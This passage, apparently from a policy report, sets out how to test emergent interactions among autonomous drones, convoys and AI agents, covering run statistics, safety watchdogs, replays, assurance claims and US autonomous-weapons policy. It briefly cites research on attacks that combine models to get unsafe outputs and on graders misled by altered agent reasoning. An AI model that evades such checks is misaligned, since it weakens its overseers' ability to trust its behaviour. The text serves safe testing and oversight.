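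Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red force. He expected the Americans to listen to his radio traffic, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger. He then struck first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. The exercise staff refloated the fleet, then ordered the red force to switch on air-defence radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and forbade it to fire on aircraft bringing troops ashore. Van Riper gave up command after the staff began overriding his orders. The official report, which Micah Zenko quotes in *Red Team* (2015), conceded that the red force's free play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

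Refloating the ships was defensible, because thousands of people were waiting to test other parts of the plan and sending them home would have wasted most of the money. Some participants also argued that the simulation had placed the fleet unrealistically close to shore and misrepresented its defences. The staff could have recorded the first result, reset the game and announced that the remaining days would follow a script. The harm came from restricting the red force while still treating the outcome as a test of the American concept.

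If two drones in a trial of AI agents weave around each other in the first hour and force everyone else to land, a director with 20 more things to test will be tempted to separate them. The rules should state beforehand what happens when one side wins early or a system disrupts the trial. Umpires should log the time and reason for each intervention. After a reset, the staff should count what follows as a new run and keep the old one in the results. The red commander should also have the right to attach a dissent to the final report.

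### Stopping a live run safely

Free play makes safety harder because nobody knows in advance where each machine will be. Planners can set boundaries, replace live weapons with simulated ones and keep people away from fast vehicles. Any participant should be able to halt the trial when someone is in danger, but only the test director should decide whether to resume.

People may react too slowly when several machines move at once. Lutz, D’Amico and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the Terminator*, describe an automatic safeguard called TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments). Its main part is a "watchdog", a processor that sits aboard the drone and checks the software that flies it. The system works as follows:

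1. Before the trial, the test director sets the limits, such as no-fly zones and minimum distances between aircraft, and chooses a response to each breach.
2. During the flight, a ground station sends the watchdog a picture of the surroundings by radio. It can include simulated aircraft and threats as well as real ones.
3. The watchdog compares this picture and the drone's own flight data with the limits.
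4. If the drone breaches a limit, the watchdog takes control away from the autonomy software and sends commands straight to the autopilot.
5. The director examines the situation and resumes the test, repeats it under slightly different conditions or moves on to another.

An operator must also be able to fly the drone by remote control. Because the watchdog gets its information about the surroundings over a radio link, planners should decide what the drone does if that link fails, and rehearse that response. They should also check which parts of TACE a range has. The Navy's Atlantic Test Range wanted only the boundary warnings, as an aid for operators on the ground, and put no extra processor on the aircraft.

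Porter and colleagues suggest that a person with remote control can take the place of a watchdog where none is available, provided that the task allows meaningful supervision. One person can probably supervise one slow vehicle this way, but probably not twelve drones.

A watchdog also changes what the testers see. If two drones are caught in a growing reaction loop, the watchdog may stop the run as soon as either strays 20 metres from its lane. The testers will then have a record of one drone leaving its lane, although a loop between the two caused it, and they will not learn how large the movement could have become.

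Testers should treat every intervention as a result and save the data from the minute before it. They should also avoid counting stopped runs as trouble-free. If the watchdog stops 6 of 30 runs, only 24 have finished without trouble, and the other 6 may be the ones in which trouble was developing.

Looser safety limits would let more behaviour develop. CNAS recommends that test safety policies account for the different risk to human life when no crew is aboard. Testers might accept two cheap drones colliding over an empty valley in order to see how a feedback loop between them ends, but the same limits would be reckless over a road full of role-players.

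### Recording what happened

Free play has no script showing what each system was supposed to be doing, so when something odd happens, investigators have to reconstruct it entirely from the records. Human observers' notes are not enough for this. An observer might write "drone turned left near trees" when the drone was responding to a pattern of pixels that no human would notice. Two situations that look identical to an observer may be quite different inputs for the software.

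Porter and colleagues want each system to have what they call a built-in infrastructure for recording data, or BIRD. At a minimum, it would record every input the system received and every action it took. They would also like it to record the steps in between, such as how the system classified an object before choosing a response, so that analysts can find out whether a mistake began in perception or in decision. These steps are easiest to record when engineers have divided the software into modules with readable outputs. In a single large neural network, it is often unclear which of the millions of internal values are worth keeping.

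Besides the recorder, programmes need a secure way to move the records off each machine, combine them and store them. An enemy who can read the records could learn how the system makes decisions, and one who can alter them could corrupt later training. Porter and colleagues advise recording broadly at first and cutting back later, because nobody yet knows which data matter.

The designs of on-board recorders usually concern one system at a time. A trial of interacting agents has additional needs:

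- All systems should use the same clock. If two drones respond to each other every half-second and their clocks differ by a second, the records can show a response before the move that caused it.
- The testers need the right to combine records from rival makers. A company may resist giving its competitor's engineers, or even the government, a detailed account of its software's decisions, so the contract should settle this before the trial.
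- Staff should record the people as well, including radio calls and what was on their screens, and should interview them after each run while they still remember why they acted.
- For agents built on language models, the record should include the instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and messages that led to each action.

The recorder can also capture decisions that a system does not carry out. An armed drone can fly an approved surveillance mission while recording which targets it would have attacked. This lets testers examine its targeting decisions without danger, but other participants cannot respond to an attack that never happens. To study their responses, the staff need to feed a simulated attack into everyone else's systems.

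### How many runs

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing it in a 20-run trial is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
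| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

Testers may not learn much from seeing a behaviour once, because they cannot tell which circumstances mattered. If the behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, they need 236 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice.

If a behaviour does not occur in *n* runs, the same calculation worked backwards gives an upper limit on its true rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence. For 30 runs the limit is about 9.5%, so a convoy system that never left a cleared lane in 30 runs could still leave it on almost one mission in ten. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, which here is 10%.

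This limit applies only to behaviour that the testers were looking for and would have recognised, and only to missions like the ones they ran. For example, thirty runs in dry weather without the behaviour are weak evidence that it won't appear in mud.

### Why runs with the same players count for less

These formulas assume that runs are independent, as coin tosses are. Runs with the same players are not independent, because a crew brings its habits to every run.

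Suppose a convoy misbehaves only when its supervisor mutes the drone's alerts, and supervisors in one crew in ten mute them. A trial with three crews has a 73% chance of including no such crew, and then the misbehaviour will not appear however many runs each crew plays. With thirty crews, that chance falls to 4%.

Statisticians often make a rough correction for this. If each crew plays *m* runs, and *ρ* measures how alike one crew's runs are on a scale from 0 to 1, then *n* runs are worth about *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.3 and three crews play ten runs each, the 30 runs are worth about 8, and the rate could still be as high as about 31% even with a clean record. If 15 crews play two runs each, the runs are worth about 23 and the limit is about 12%. In a small trial *ρ* is usually a guess, so testers should try several values.

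Players also learn. If the red force discovers in run 7 that a dust cloud scatters the convoy, it will probably use dust in every later run. The convoy then scatters in 15 of 21 runs, but this does not mean that it will scatter on 71% of missions. The testers should report the result as one valuable discovery, made in run 7 and exploited in later runs. If they also want a rate, they need other red teams that have not spoken to the first.

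The Squad X result is limited in the same way. If the eight Marines' attempts had been independent, their perfect score would imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 69% for such attempts. But two of them shared a box, and all eight had spent the same week with the same detector. So although the trial is excellent evidence that Marines could beat the detector, it is a poor basis for estimating how often others would.

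Money is usually better spent on more crews than on more runs per crew, though each new crew needs training. Crews can do much of this training in simulators before they arrive at the range.

### What a trial has to pay for

A planner who asks only for range time and fuel will run a poor trial, because each of the resources below meets a need that the others cannot.

| Item | What the money buys | What happens without it |
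|---|---|---|
| Range time | Set-up, practice, runs, resets and a margin for bad weather | Crews are still learning when the last run ends |
| Platforms | Every system in the group, with spares and maintainers | One breakdown changes the group under test |
| Red-force players | Skilled people, time to study the systems and enemy-style equipment | The enemy is predictable |
| Instruments | Recorders, a common clock, storage and safety equipment | Testers see an odd event but cannot reconstruct it |
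| Analysts | People who examine the records during the trial as well as afterwards | The crews have gone home before anyone spots the problem |
| Repeat runs | Time and equipment held back for follow-up | A strange result remains an anecdote |

Suppose a trial team books a range for ten working days. Set-up and practice take two days and bad weather takes one, leaving seven for runs. Each run lasts two hours and resetting takes about another hour, so the team can complete three runs a day, or 21 in all. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, the team has a 35% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance would require 149 runs, which would take 50 days of running, or more than seven such bookings.

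Few programmes will pay for 149 live runs, so most of the runs have to be simulated, using real operators and real decision software. A trial could combine 21 live runs with 128 simulated ones, but they can be counted together only if the emergent behaviour occurs as often in simulation as on the range. Live runs should therefore concentrate on the physical effects that the simulator handles worst.

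Simulated forces, such as those from the TACE ground station, can also reduce the number of platforms a trial needs. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon supply testers and contractors with common, validated simulation tools, including shared models of threats. However, an error in a shared tool would affect every programme that used it.

### Who should run the trial and pay for it

US programmes normally pay for their own testing. Military users of the main test ranges pay the direct costs of a test, while the ranges' own budgets cover most of the overhead. This arrangement suits a trial of one new drone, but it works less well for testing how systems interact. A programme manager who spends ten range days finding out that the drone disrupts another service's convoy has paid for a result that delays the programme and starts a dispute with that service. The Defense Science Board (2024) found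 that testing built around individual acquisitions has difficulty with joint missions, among other areas, and called for the Pentagon to expand testing beyond that framework.

If each programme runs its own trials, testing can start now, without waiting for a new organisation. The programme's staff also know their system best, can fix it quickly and can hold a trial when the software is ready. But the programmes will compete for the same aircraft, ranges and specialists.

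The central authority that Porter and colleagues favour would resemble the existing joint organisation that tests whether systems can exchange data. The regular joint exercise they propose would be open to autonomous systems that are sufficiently mature or already in service, and would cost less than a separate event for each system. The commands that fight wars would also take part, because their troops need to practise with the same systems.

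An exercise that also trains troops may attract more money, but training and testing can conflict. A commander who has brought 2,000 soldiers to practise an assault will not want a drone fault to stop them on the first morning. This pressure can lead organisers to curtail free play, as in Millennium Challenge 2002, when they refloated the ships the opposing force had sunk and restricted what it could do next. One way to reduce the conflict is to reserve separate days for free play and have them run by a test official who does not report to the exercise commander.

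The exercise would not supply many runs either. Ten runs a year give an 18% chance of seeing the behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, and the software will have changed before the next event. This matters less if the exercise is used mainly as Porter and colleagues want, to check the simulations and find odd behaviour for others to examine. It would be reasonable for the central authority to be responsible for the exercise, the shared simulation and the choice of which systems to combine, and for programmes to pay for detailed follow-up on their own systems. When the fault lies between two programmes, someone with authority over both has to decide who pays. Porter and colleagues call for a mechanism to do this but do not design one.

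### The 2025 cut to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon has since moved away from central testing capacity. In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He also ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. Cutting 48 posts cannot save that much, so most of the savings would presumably come from contractors and the work they did.

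Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes adequately. CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that the order followed concern over the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the proposed US missile shield.

Hegseth's reasoning has some merit where a service's own test agency already does the work, but it is weaker for emergent behaviour. No single service is responsible for how an Army convoy and an Air Force drone interact, so central staff who examine this duplicate very little.

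The smaller office has since proposed merging the stages of testing and announced its overhaul of test policy. Schmidt and Guertin, who both ran the office before the cut, agree in part, suggesting that validated evidence from developmental testing could count towards operational findings earlier. But they insist on rigorous and independent testing, because the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. They note that Project Replicator, a scheme to buy drones quickly, went from concept to contract in as little as 110 days, compared with the usual 12 to 18 months. In a programme moving that fast, a manager under pressure would find it hard to defend ten working weeks for 149 live runs, and few outsiders would be left to help make the case.

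It is difficult to measure whether the cut has let more harmful interactions through, because interactions that nobody looks for go unrecorded. One practical sign would be the number of trials each year that test several programmes' systems together under an independent director. If that number falls while the number of autonomous systems rises, the critics were probably right about this part of the office's work.

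### Combining free play with scripted trials

Free play is expensive, nobody can repeat a run exactly, and so much varies at once that the cause of an odd event is hard to find. These would be decisive reasons against using it if it were the only form of testing, but scripted runs can cover much of what it does badly.

A planner with 21 live runs might start with four scripted runs to see how the systems behave alone or with predictable partners, then use twelve free-play runs to look for surprises. The planner would keep the last five in reserve so that testers could recreate the circumstances of an odd event and change one thing at a time.

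This mixture reduces the chance of seeing a given behaviour. One that occurs in 10% of runs has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in 21 free-play runs, but only a 72% chance in 12. The mixture also gives the testers a baseline for comparison and some chance of finding out why the behaviour occurred. That seems worthwhile, except late in a programme when earlier trials have already supplied the baseline.

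Testers can repeat a trial's starting conditions but not the players' choices. Over many runs, they can learn how frequently an event happens, which is often what a commander needs to know. They can also use on-board records to recreate the seconds before an event in a simulation, then run it forward from there with one drone removed. If the event no longer happens, that drone may have helped cause it, which testers can check in a live scripted run.

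The cost objection is the hardest to answer, because a free-play trial may find nothing and a budget officer will ask what the money bought. Thirty clean runs set an upper limit of 9.5%, or a higher one if few crews took part. Planners should state that figure in the funding request, before the trial, so that nobody later presents a clean result as proof of safety. If the money runs short halfway through, they should cut some of the remaining free-play runs before they touch the reserve.

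## From trial results to a decision to field

A free-play trial produces many records and, usually, a few events that nobody can explain at first. The trial staff have to work out what caused each of these events, then decide what claims the results as a whole support. An approving authority can then decide whether to field the systems, and on what terms.

### Sorting an odd event

Suppose that during the supply trial, the instruments record one of the six robotic vehicles leaving the cleared lane at 04:12 and stopping in a field. The record may be wrong. If it is right, the cause may be a fault in the vehicle, a person's mistake, or the way the vehicle, the drones, the planning agent and the crew affected one another. Each explanation calls for a different fix.

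Instruments are the easiest to check, so testers should start there. A satellite-navigation log can be wrong by several metres, enough to show a vehicle outside its lane when it never left. Drone video or tyre tracks would show whether it did, because neither depends on the vehicle's receiver.

If the event was real, testers can send the vehicle down the same stretch of road by itself. If it leaves the lane again, the vehicle has a fault of its own. If it stays in the lane on several passes, something else probably contributed, and testers can bring back the other participants until the event recurs.

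Feeding the vehicle's recorded sensor data back into its software only confirms how the software reacts to those inputs. If a drone raised dust in front of the vehicle, the recording contains the dust, so the software may swerve again and the vehicle may seem to be solely at fault even though the drone contributed.

Testers should be slow to blame a person. If a supervisor muted a drone's alerts, for example, better training may fix the problem if one crew in ten does this, but if seven in ten do, the alerts are probably too frequent and the fault lies in how the system and its crews work together. Testing a second crew at the same tempo, without telling them what happened, can help show which explanation is right.

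Some events have several causes, and others stay unexplained. Testers should keep a separate category for unexplained events and show it to the approving authority. Otherwise they may label these events "instrument errors" because that explanation is the easiest to accept.

### Reconstructing the event from logs

Analysts merge the records into one timeline, note the source of each input and work backwards from the event. For the stray vehicle, they might find this sequence:

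1. At 04:11:38, the planning agent orders a surveillance drone to fly below the cloud.
2. At 04:11:50, the drone's rotors raise dust over the road.
3. At 04:11:52, the vehicle's software labels the dust as a shell burst.
4. At 04:11:53, the vehicle leaves the lane.

The timeline also contains a radio call from the company commander at 04:11:45, which may have had nothing to do with the change in behaviour. Richard and colleagues note that tracing shows which memories, plans, tools and messages an agent was using when its behaviour changed, but not which of them caused the change. If every input is recorded with its source, time and route, analysts can at least separate the conditions that testers set from the information the agent chose to fetch. To identify the cause, they have to rerun the event with something changed.

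### Replaying it with one agent changed

There are two ways to replay an event. In the first, one agent runs again while the test equipment plays back everything that agent originally received, including tool results and other agents' messages. This works well for checking the agent's decisions, but the recorded drone cannot react to them. Once the agent does something new, the rest of the recording no longer fits the situation.

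In the second, testers restart the whole group in simulation from shortly before the event and let every agent respond. They can then change one participant at a time:

- Freezing an agent means holding its action or settings fixed, for example by keeping the drone at 200 metres.
- Replacing an agent means substituting an earlier version, another maker's product, a scripted stand-in or a person.
- For an agent with memory, testers can alter what it remembers while keeping its tools and surroundings the same, then compare it with a copy that has no memory.

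Richard and colleagues describe the memory test as "state fuzzing". Tracing a change in behaviour to a particular memory is possible only if the system labelled that memory with its source when storing it. Few systems in service appear to do this.

Changing one agent at a time can mislead testers about the cause of a behaviour. If two drones each raise enough dust to scatter the convoy, freezing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. If the convoy scatters only when both are present, freezing either one prevents it, so each appears to be the sole cause. Testers also need to change agents in combination.

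### A two-by-two example

Suppose the makers of drones A and B both issue software updates. Testers run the same mission with all four combinations of old and new software, and count a failure whenever the drones come closer to each other than the minimum separation. The failure rates in this example are invented.

| | B not updated | B updated |
|---|---|---|
| A not updated | 1% | 1% |
| A updated | 2% | 14% |

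With neither update, 1% of runs fail. Updating only A adds one percentage point, and updating only B adds nothing. If the updates did not interact, updating both would give a failure rate of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2%. The actual rate is 14%, so the interaction accounts for 12 percentage points.

Each maker could test its own update against the other's old software and honestly report a failure rate of 1% or 2%. The table also shows why the makers can't divide the blame by percentages. Withdrawing A's update would cut the failure rate by 13 percentage points and withdrawing B's by 12, which adds up to more than the 14 points to be explained. Either withdrawal would nearly solve the problem, so the choice should depend on which update the force needs more.

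With 200 runs in each cell, the 12-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way at 95% confidence. With 20 runs in each, the margin would be about 18 points, which is too wide to rule out chance. Most comparisons of this kind will therefore have to be run in simulation. Testers should also run the four combinations in random order, because a crew that meets the double update last will have had the most practice.

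Whether two updates interact can depend on how testers measure the effect. Suppose the failure rate were 5% with neither update, 10% with A's alone, 15% with B's alone and 30% with both. A's update doubles the failures, B's triples them and the two together multiply them by six, so there is no interaction in relative terms. But adding the separate effects in percentage points predicts 20%, so by that measure there is an interaction. A commander will usually care more about the ten extra failures in every 100 missions. In the main example both methods predict 2%, so the choice makes no difference.

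### Why a replay can fail

An agent that behaves partly at random may not repeat its behaviour when a trial is replayed. If the same starting point leads to the event one time in five, there is about an 11% chance that the event won't occur in any of ten replays. Fixing the random numbers makes replays more consistent, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which language models varied between runs even under settings that users expected to remove the variation. A replay without the event is therefore weak evidence that the event was a fluke, and testers should compare rates over many replays.

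When staff rerun an event, an agent with memory must start from the memory it had before the event. If staff saved only an end-of-day copy of that memory, it may already include a record of the vehicle going astray, and the planning agent may route the convoy differently. Staff should save a copy of the memory before every run, since nobody knows in advance which run will matter.

People are a harder problem because nobody can restore their earlier state of mind. A supervisor who knows that the vehicle will leave the lane will watch for it. Fresh crews avoid this if the staff also give them ordinary missions, so that they don't guess that something is about to go wrong. But fresh crews have different habits, so the event may not recur if it depended on one supervisor's way of working.

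### What claim do the results support?

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. No realistic number of runs could support the claim that the convoy is safe. A narrower claim might be that the convoy, with these software versions and these two drones, leaves its lane on fewer than one in ten dry-weather missions. Thirty independent runs with no lane departures would be just enough to support that, but the case would still need an argument that the trial resembled real missions.

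Richard and colleagues examine this argument for agents that assist command staffs. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices, asked what each one assumes, and identified eight assumptions that agentic systems weaken. The wording and examples below simplify theirs.

| Assumption | How an agentic system can break it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that a few tests can represent | Moving a maintenance unit and removing the unit that screens the main attack look like the same kind of order |
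| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | An ally's system joins later, with its own rules of engagement |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on the last, so small early differences grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour without a software update |
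| The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities during the mission |
| Parts behave in a group as they did alone | Each agent receives what another agent writes, which no tester supplied |
| A person can supervise and intervene | Recommendations arrive faster than the person can check them |

The paper's main conclusion is that agentic systems weaken the argument linking the evidence to the claims, but leave the claims and evidence themselves intact. A test can be accurate and follow every procedure, yet provide little information about the system in service.

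To repair the argument, Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims. Three concern what testers can specify in advance. The first is that the agent is trustworthy for a defined role and context. Developers of self-driving cars make similar claims about particular roads and weather, but an enemy makes military conditions much harder to list. The second is that testers can recognise a dangerous plan even when its final answer looks acceptable, which means examining every step. Language models can help to grade the steps, but in an expert-annotated benchmark, no model graded well across all types of task. When researchers in another experiment altered agents' written reasoning but not their actions, the graders' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. The third claim is that software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the agent carries them out. This works for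 a rule such as "no order to fire without a named officer's approval", but nobody can reduce an entire mission to such rules.

Three more claims concern stability: that testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, that they can trace the change to its source, and that corrections reach every part of the system in time. Testers trace changes using the logs, replays and memory tests described above. Correction is difficult because a false report may have spread into summaries, shared memories and other agents' plans before anyone withdraws it.

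### Four claims about groups of agents

The remaining four claims matter most for emergent behaviour.

The composition claim is that testers have re-established, for the group as a whole, the confidence they gained from testing its parts, and can measure, limit and explain any difference. To support this claim, Richard and colleagues suggest running the same scenarios while varying how the agents are organised and coordinated, much as the two-by-two example varies software versions. They cite work in which the choice of coordinating software affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

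They also recommend attacking the assembled group. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This is some of the best evidence that a group of models can be unsafe even if each model is safe alone. However, the attacker combined the models in order to cause harm, so the figure does not predict how often a command network would fail by accident. Richard and colleagues found no published standard procedure for such attacks, even at leading AI companies. They support reopening the assurance case whenever an agent joins or leaves the group.

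The interfaces claim is that testers can observe and describe what passes between the agents. Testers can make small changes to the messages and watch the effects further along. For example, they might change "reach the bridge by 06:00" to "reach the bridge around 06:00", then count how often the supply plan arrives late. Repeating this at every handover shows where small changes of meaning grow. Standard message formats that record who gave authority to whom would make this easier, but they are still emerging.

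The attribution and propagation claim is that testers can trace a group's failure to its origin and describe how errors spread. Engineers have long planted known faults in systems to see how they respond, and testers can do the same between agents. Suppose testers plant 50 false vehicle labels. The mapping software passes on 40 of them, and the planning agent passes on 38 of those 40. The planning agent is barely checking what it receives, so an independent check there could help. This kind of test shows how errors spread, but not how often real ones start. Testers can use a list of 14 failure types by Cemri and colleagues as a starting point for choosing which faults to plant. Separate validating agents can also inspect each handover, but they are better at catching malformed messages than well-written falsehoods.

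The emergence claim is that testers have detected and described any new capability or goal that the group has acquired. This is the hardest claim to support, because testers cannot plant or vary something that nobody has thought of. Free play and attacks on the assembled group may turn up examples, but to recognise a subtle one, testers first need to know how much the group varies from run to run. An honest claim would list what the testers looked for, how many runs they made and what they found. It should also cover dangerous behaviour that involves no new capability or goal, such as two drones reacting to each other in a growing loop that may make them crash.

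The paper's limits affect how planners should use it. It lists supervision by operators as its eighth assumption but does not assess what evidence could support it, so it leaves out one of the main sources of trouble. It contains no original tests and relies on public documents and about a dozen interviews with people the researchers knew, so it may miss good practice in classified programmes. It also excludes rule-based systems and traditional machine learning, so it does not directly cover two loitering munitions with fixed target classifiers. It appeared only in August 2026, and other researchers have had little time to test its proposals. The ten claims are a useful checklist for planners, but nobody has yet shown that a system that satisfies them is safer in service.

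### The choices open to the approving authority

An authority that receives such evidence has options between full approval and rejection. Suppose it must decide about the two updated drones, whose failure rate together is 14%.

The military can field both drones within narrow operating limits, for example by forbidding units to fly them in the same area. This depends on units obeying the limit under pressure. If the failure rate is 2% when the drones stay apart and 14% when they fly together, and units break the limit on one mission in ten, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 14% = 3.2%. Missions that break the limit then account for nearly half of the failures. A software lock would be more reliable than a written rule, although a commander may need to override it.

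A military can field some functions first, such as surveillance without attack. This reduces the harm from a bad decision but not from a collision, since a drone takes up the same airspace whether or not it is allowed to fire.

One option is to field the drones only to selected users. Well-trained units are more likely to notice and report problems, though the system may perform better with them than it would with other units. A small fleet also produces far fewer encounters between drones, since ten drones form about a seventeenth as many pairs as forty. An interaction that occurs only in large groups may not appear at all.

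Finally, the authority can withhold approval, which makes sense when the possible harm is severe and no limit would contain it. Whichever option it chooses, it should state what remains unknown. Richard and colleagues recommend giving each remaining uncertainty an owner and setting conditions under which the approval expires, such as a date, a software update or the arrival of a new system.

### Graded autonomy

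Porter and colleagues propose "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding" for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They compare it to the training of hospital doctors. Developers train the system to perform all its functions, but the armed force certifies only the least risky one and fields the system under supervision. While the system does that job, it records what it would have done with its riskier functions. Analysts judge those decisions, and the force gradually permits riskier functions and reduces supervision as the system proves competent.

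An armed drone might start with surveillance. If its recorded targeting decisions are good, it may next propose targets to an operator, then attack after the operator approves. It is best to change only the function or only the level of supervision at each step. If both change at once and performance falls, nobody will know which change caused it.

The great advantage is realism, because the evidence comes from real missions, real crews and perhaps a real enemy. But the record becomes less reliable after the first decision that the drone does not carry out. If the drone would have destroyed a vehicle at 10:00, its later records include a target that would no longer exist. Analysts should give most weight to the first such decision in each sequence.

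The method is weaker for testing interactions, because other systems never respond to an attack that is only recorded, not carried out. Promoting drones one at a time can also miss problems between them. Drones A and B may each do well at proposing targets while the other only watches, but they may confuse each other when both propose targets, as in the fourth cell of the two-by-two table. Each promotion should therefore include a trial with the drone's neighbours at the level they will have in service.

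### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Autonomous weapons come under a separate US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. Under its definition, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its main requirements are:

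- The design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapon uses force.
- The weapon must go through rigorous checks of its hardware and software and realistic developmental and operational testing.
- Testing must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
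- Changes after operational testing must go through further testing, to make sure that they have not weakened critical safety features.
- Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt.

The requirement for an adapting enemy is a good argument for giving the red force free play. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies about the 2012 version, says that phrase did not appear in US defence policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both versions for leaving "appropriate" undefined. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the US government has defended the vagueness,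 arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

The exemptions from senior review cover semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The Patriot shootdowns involved a defensive system with operators present, so an exemption does not mean that interactions are unlikely. Outsiders also cannot check how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

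The directive poses a greater difficulty for emergent behaviour because it treats the weapon system as the unit to approve. Retesting drone A after its update could show a 2% failure rate and intact safety features, even though the pair fails 14% of the time. Just Security adds that it is unclear where agents that plan and recommend attacks fit into the definitions, and that future weapons may be parts of a larger network of intelligent systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. A review could then cover interactions along the chain, but officials would have to decide where that system ends and who is responsible for it.

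On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no update has been publicly reported, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Congress may also intervene. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive, and its Senate counterpart drafted more detailed rules (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both expire if Congress does not finish work on them by 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)).

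### Weighing delay against an unseen interaction

People also die when a useful system is fielded late. At the end of September, Hegseth said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", and Reuters reported an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

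On a simple calculation, extra testing is worth the delay if it is expected to prevent more casualties than the system would prevent during the delay, which means *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *t* × *b*. *p* is the chance that a harmful interaction exists, *d* is the chance that the extra testing would find it in time to prevent the harm, *L* is the number of casualties the interaction would otherwise cause, *t* is the length of the delay in months, and *b* is the number of casualties the system would prevent each month.

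Suppose a new counter-drone weapon would prevent four casualties a month, and testers want three more months. Waiting would lead to 12 casualties that the weapon would have prevented. If there is a 10% chance of an interaction that would cause 60 casualties, and the extra testing has a 50% chance of finding it, the testing would prevent an average of three casualties, so the authority should field the weapon now. If the chance of the interaction is 40% and it would cause 100 casualties, the testing would prevent an average of 20, so the authority should wait. In peacetime the weapon may prevent almost no casualties, which makes waiting much easier to justify.

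Nobody knows *p* or *L* precisely, but writing down a range for each makes both sides state what they believe. The calculation also shows why staged fielding is attractive. If the authority first equips the quarter of its units in the heaviest fighting, it might keep half of the benefit while exposing far fewer people to an unknown interaction. Those units would have to report trouble quickly, and testing would have to continue meanwhile.

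Current US policy gives more attention to the harm caused by delay. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November memo from Hegseth aimed to reform the slow approval of counter-drone weapons. The plan for the new Autonomous Warfare Command sets dates for guidance to the services, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander by 7 January 2027, but none of the milestones that Vincent lists concerns testing. Adding one would take little effort. For example, before the command approves any two autonomous systems for use in the same area, it could require a joint free-play trial and publication of the lowest failure rate that the trial could rule out.

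## Monitoring systems after fielding

Approval to field a system rests on tests of one version of it, working with particular other systems against a particular enemy, and all of these change in service. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems says that complete testing beforehand is often impossible and that many of the worst failures are very rare. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 sorties has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a 30-run trial, but a force that flies 200 sorties a week should expect about two such failures a year.

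### What changes after approval

Software updates are the easiest change to see. If 12 systems are each updated every 90 days, on different dates, the force operates a new combination of versions about once a week. *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a proposal from the US National Security Agency, predicts that cooperating agents will receive updates on different schedules. For example, some may adopt encryption before others, which can disrupt the timing of the data they share.

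Troops also find new uses for their equipment. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which operators learned to use against moving vehicles. An autonomous system may have nobody at the controls to notice that it can't do a new task.

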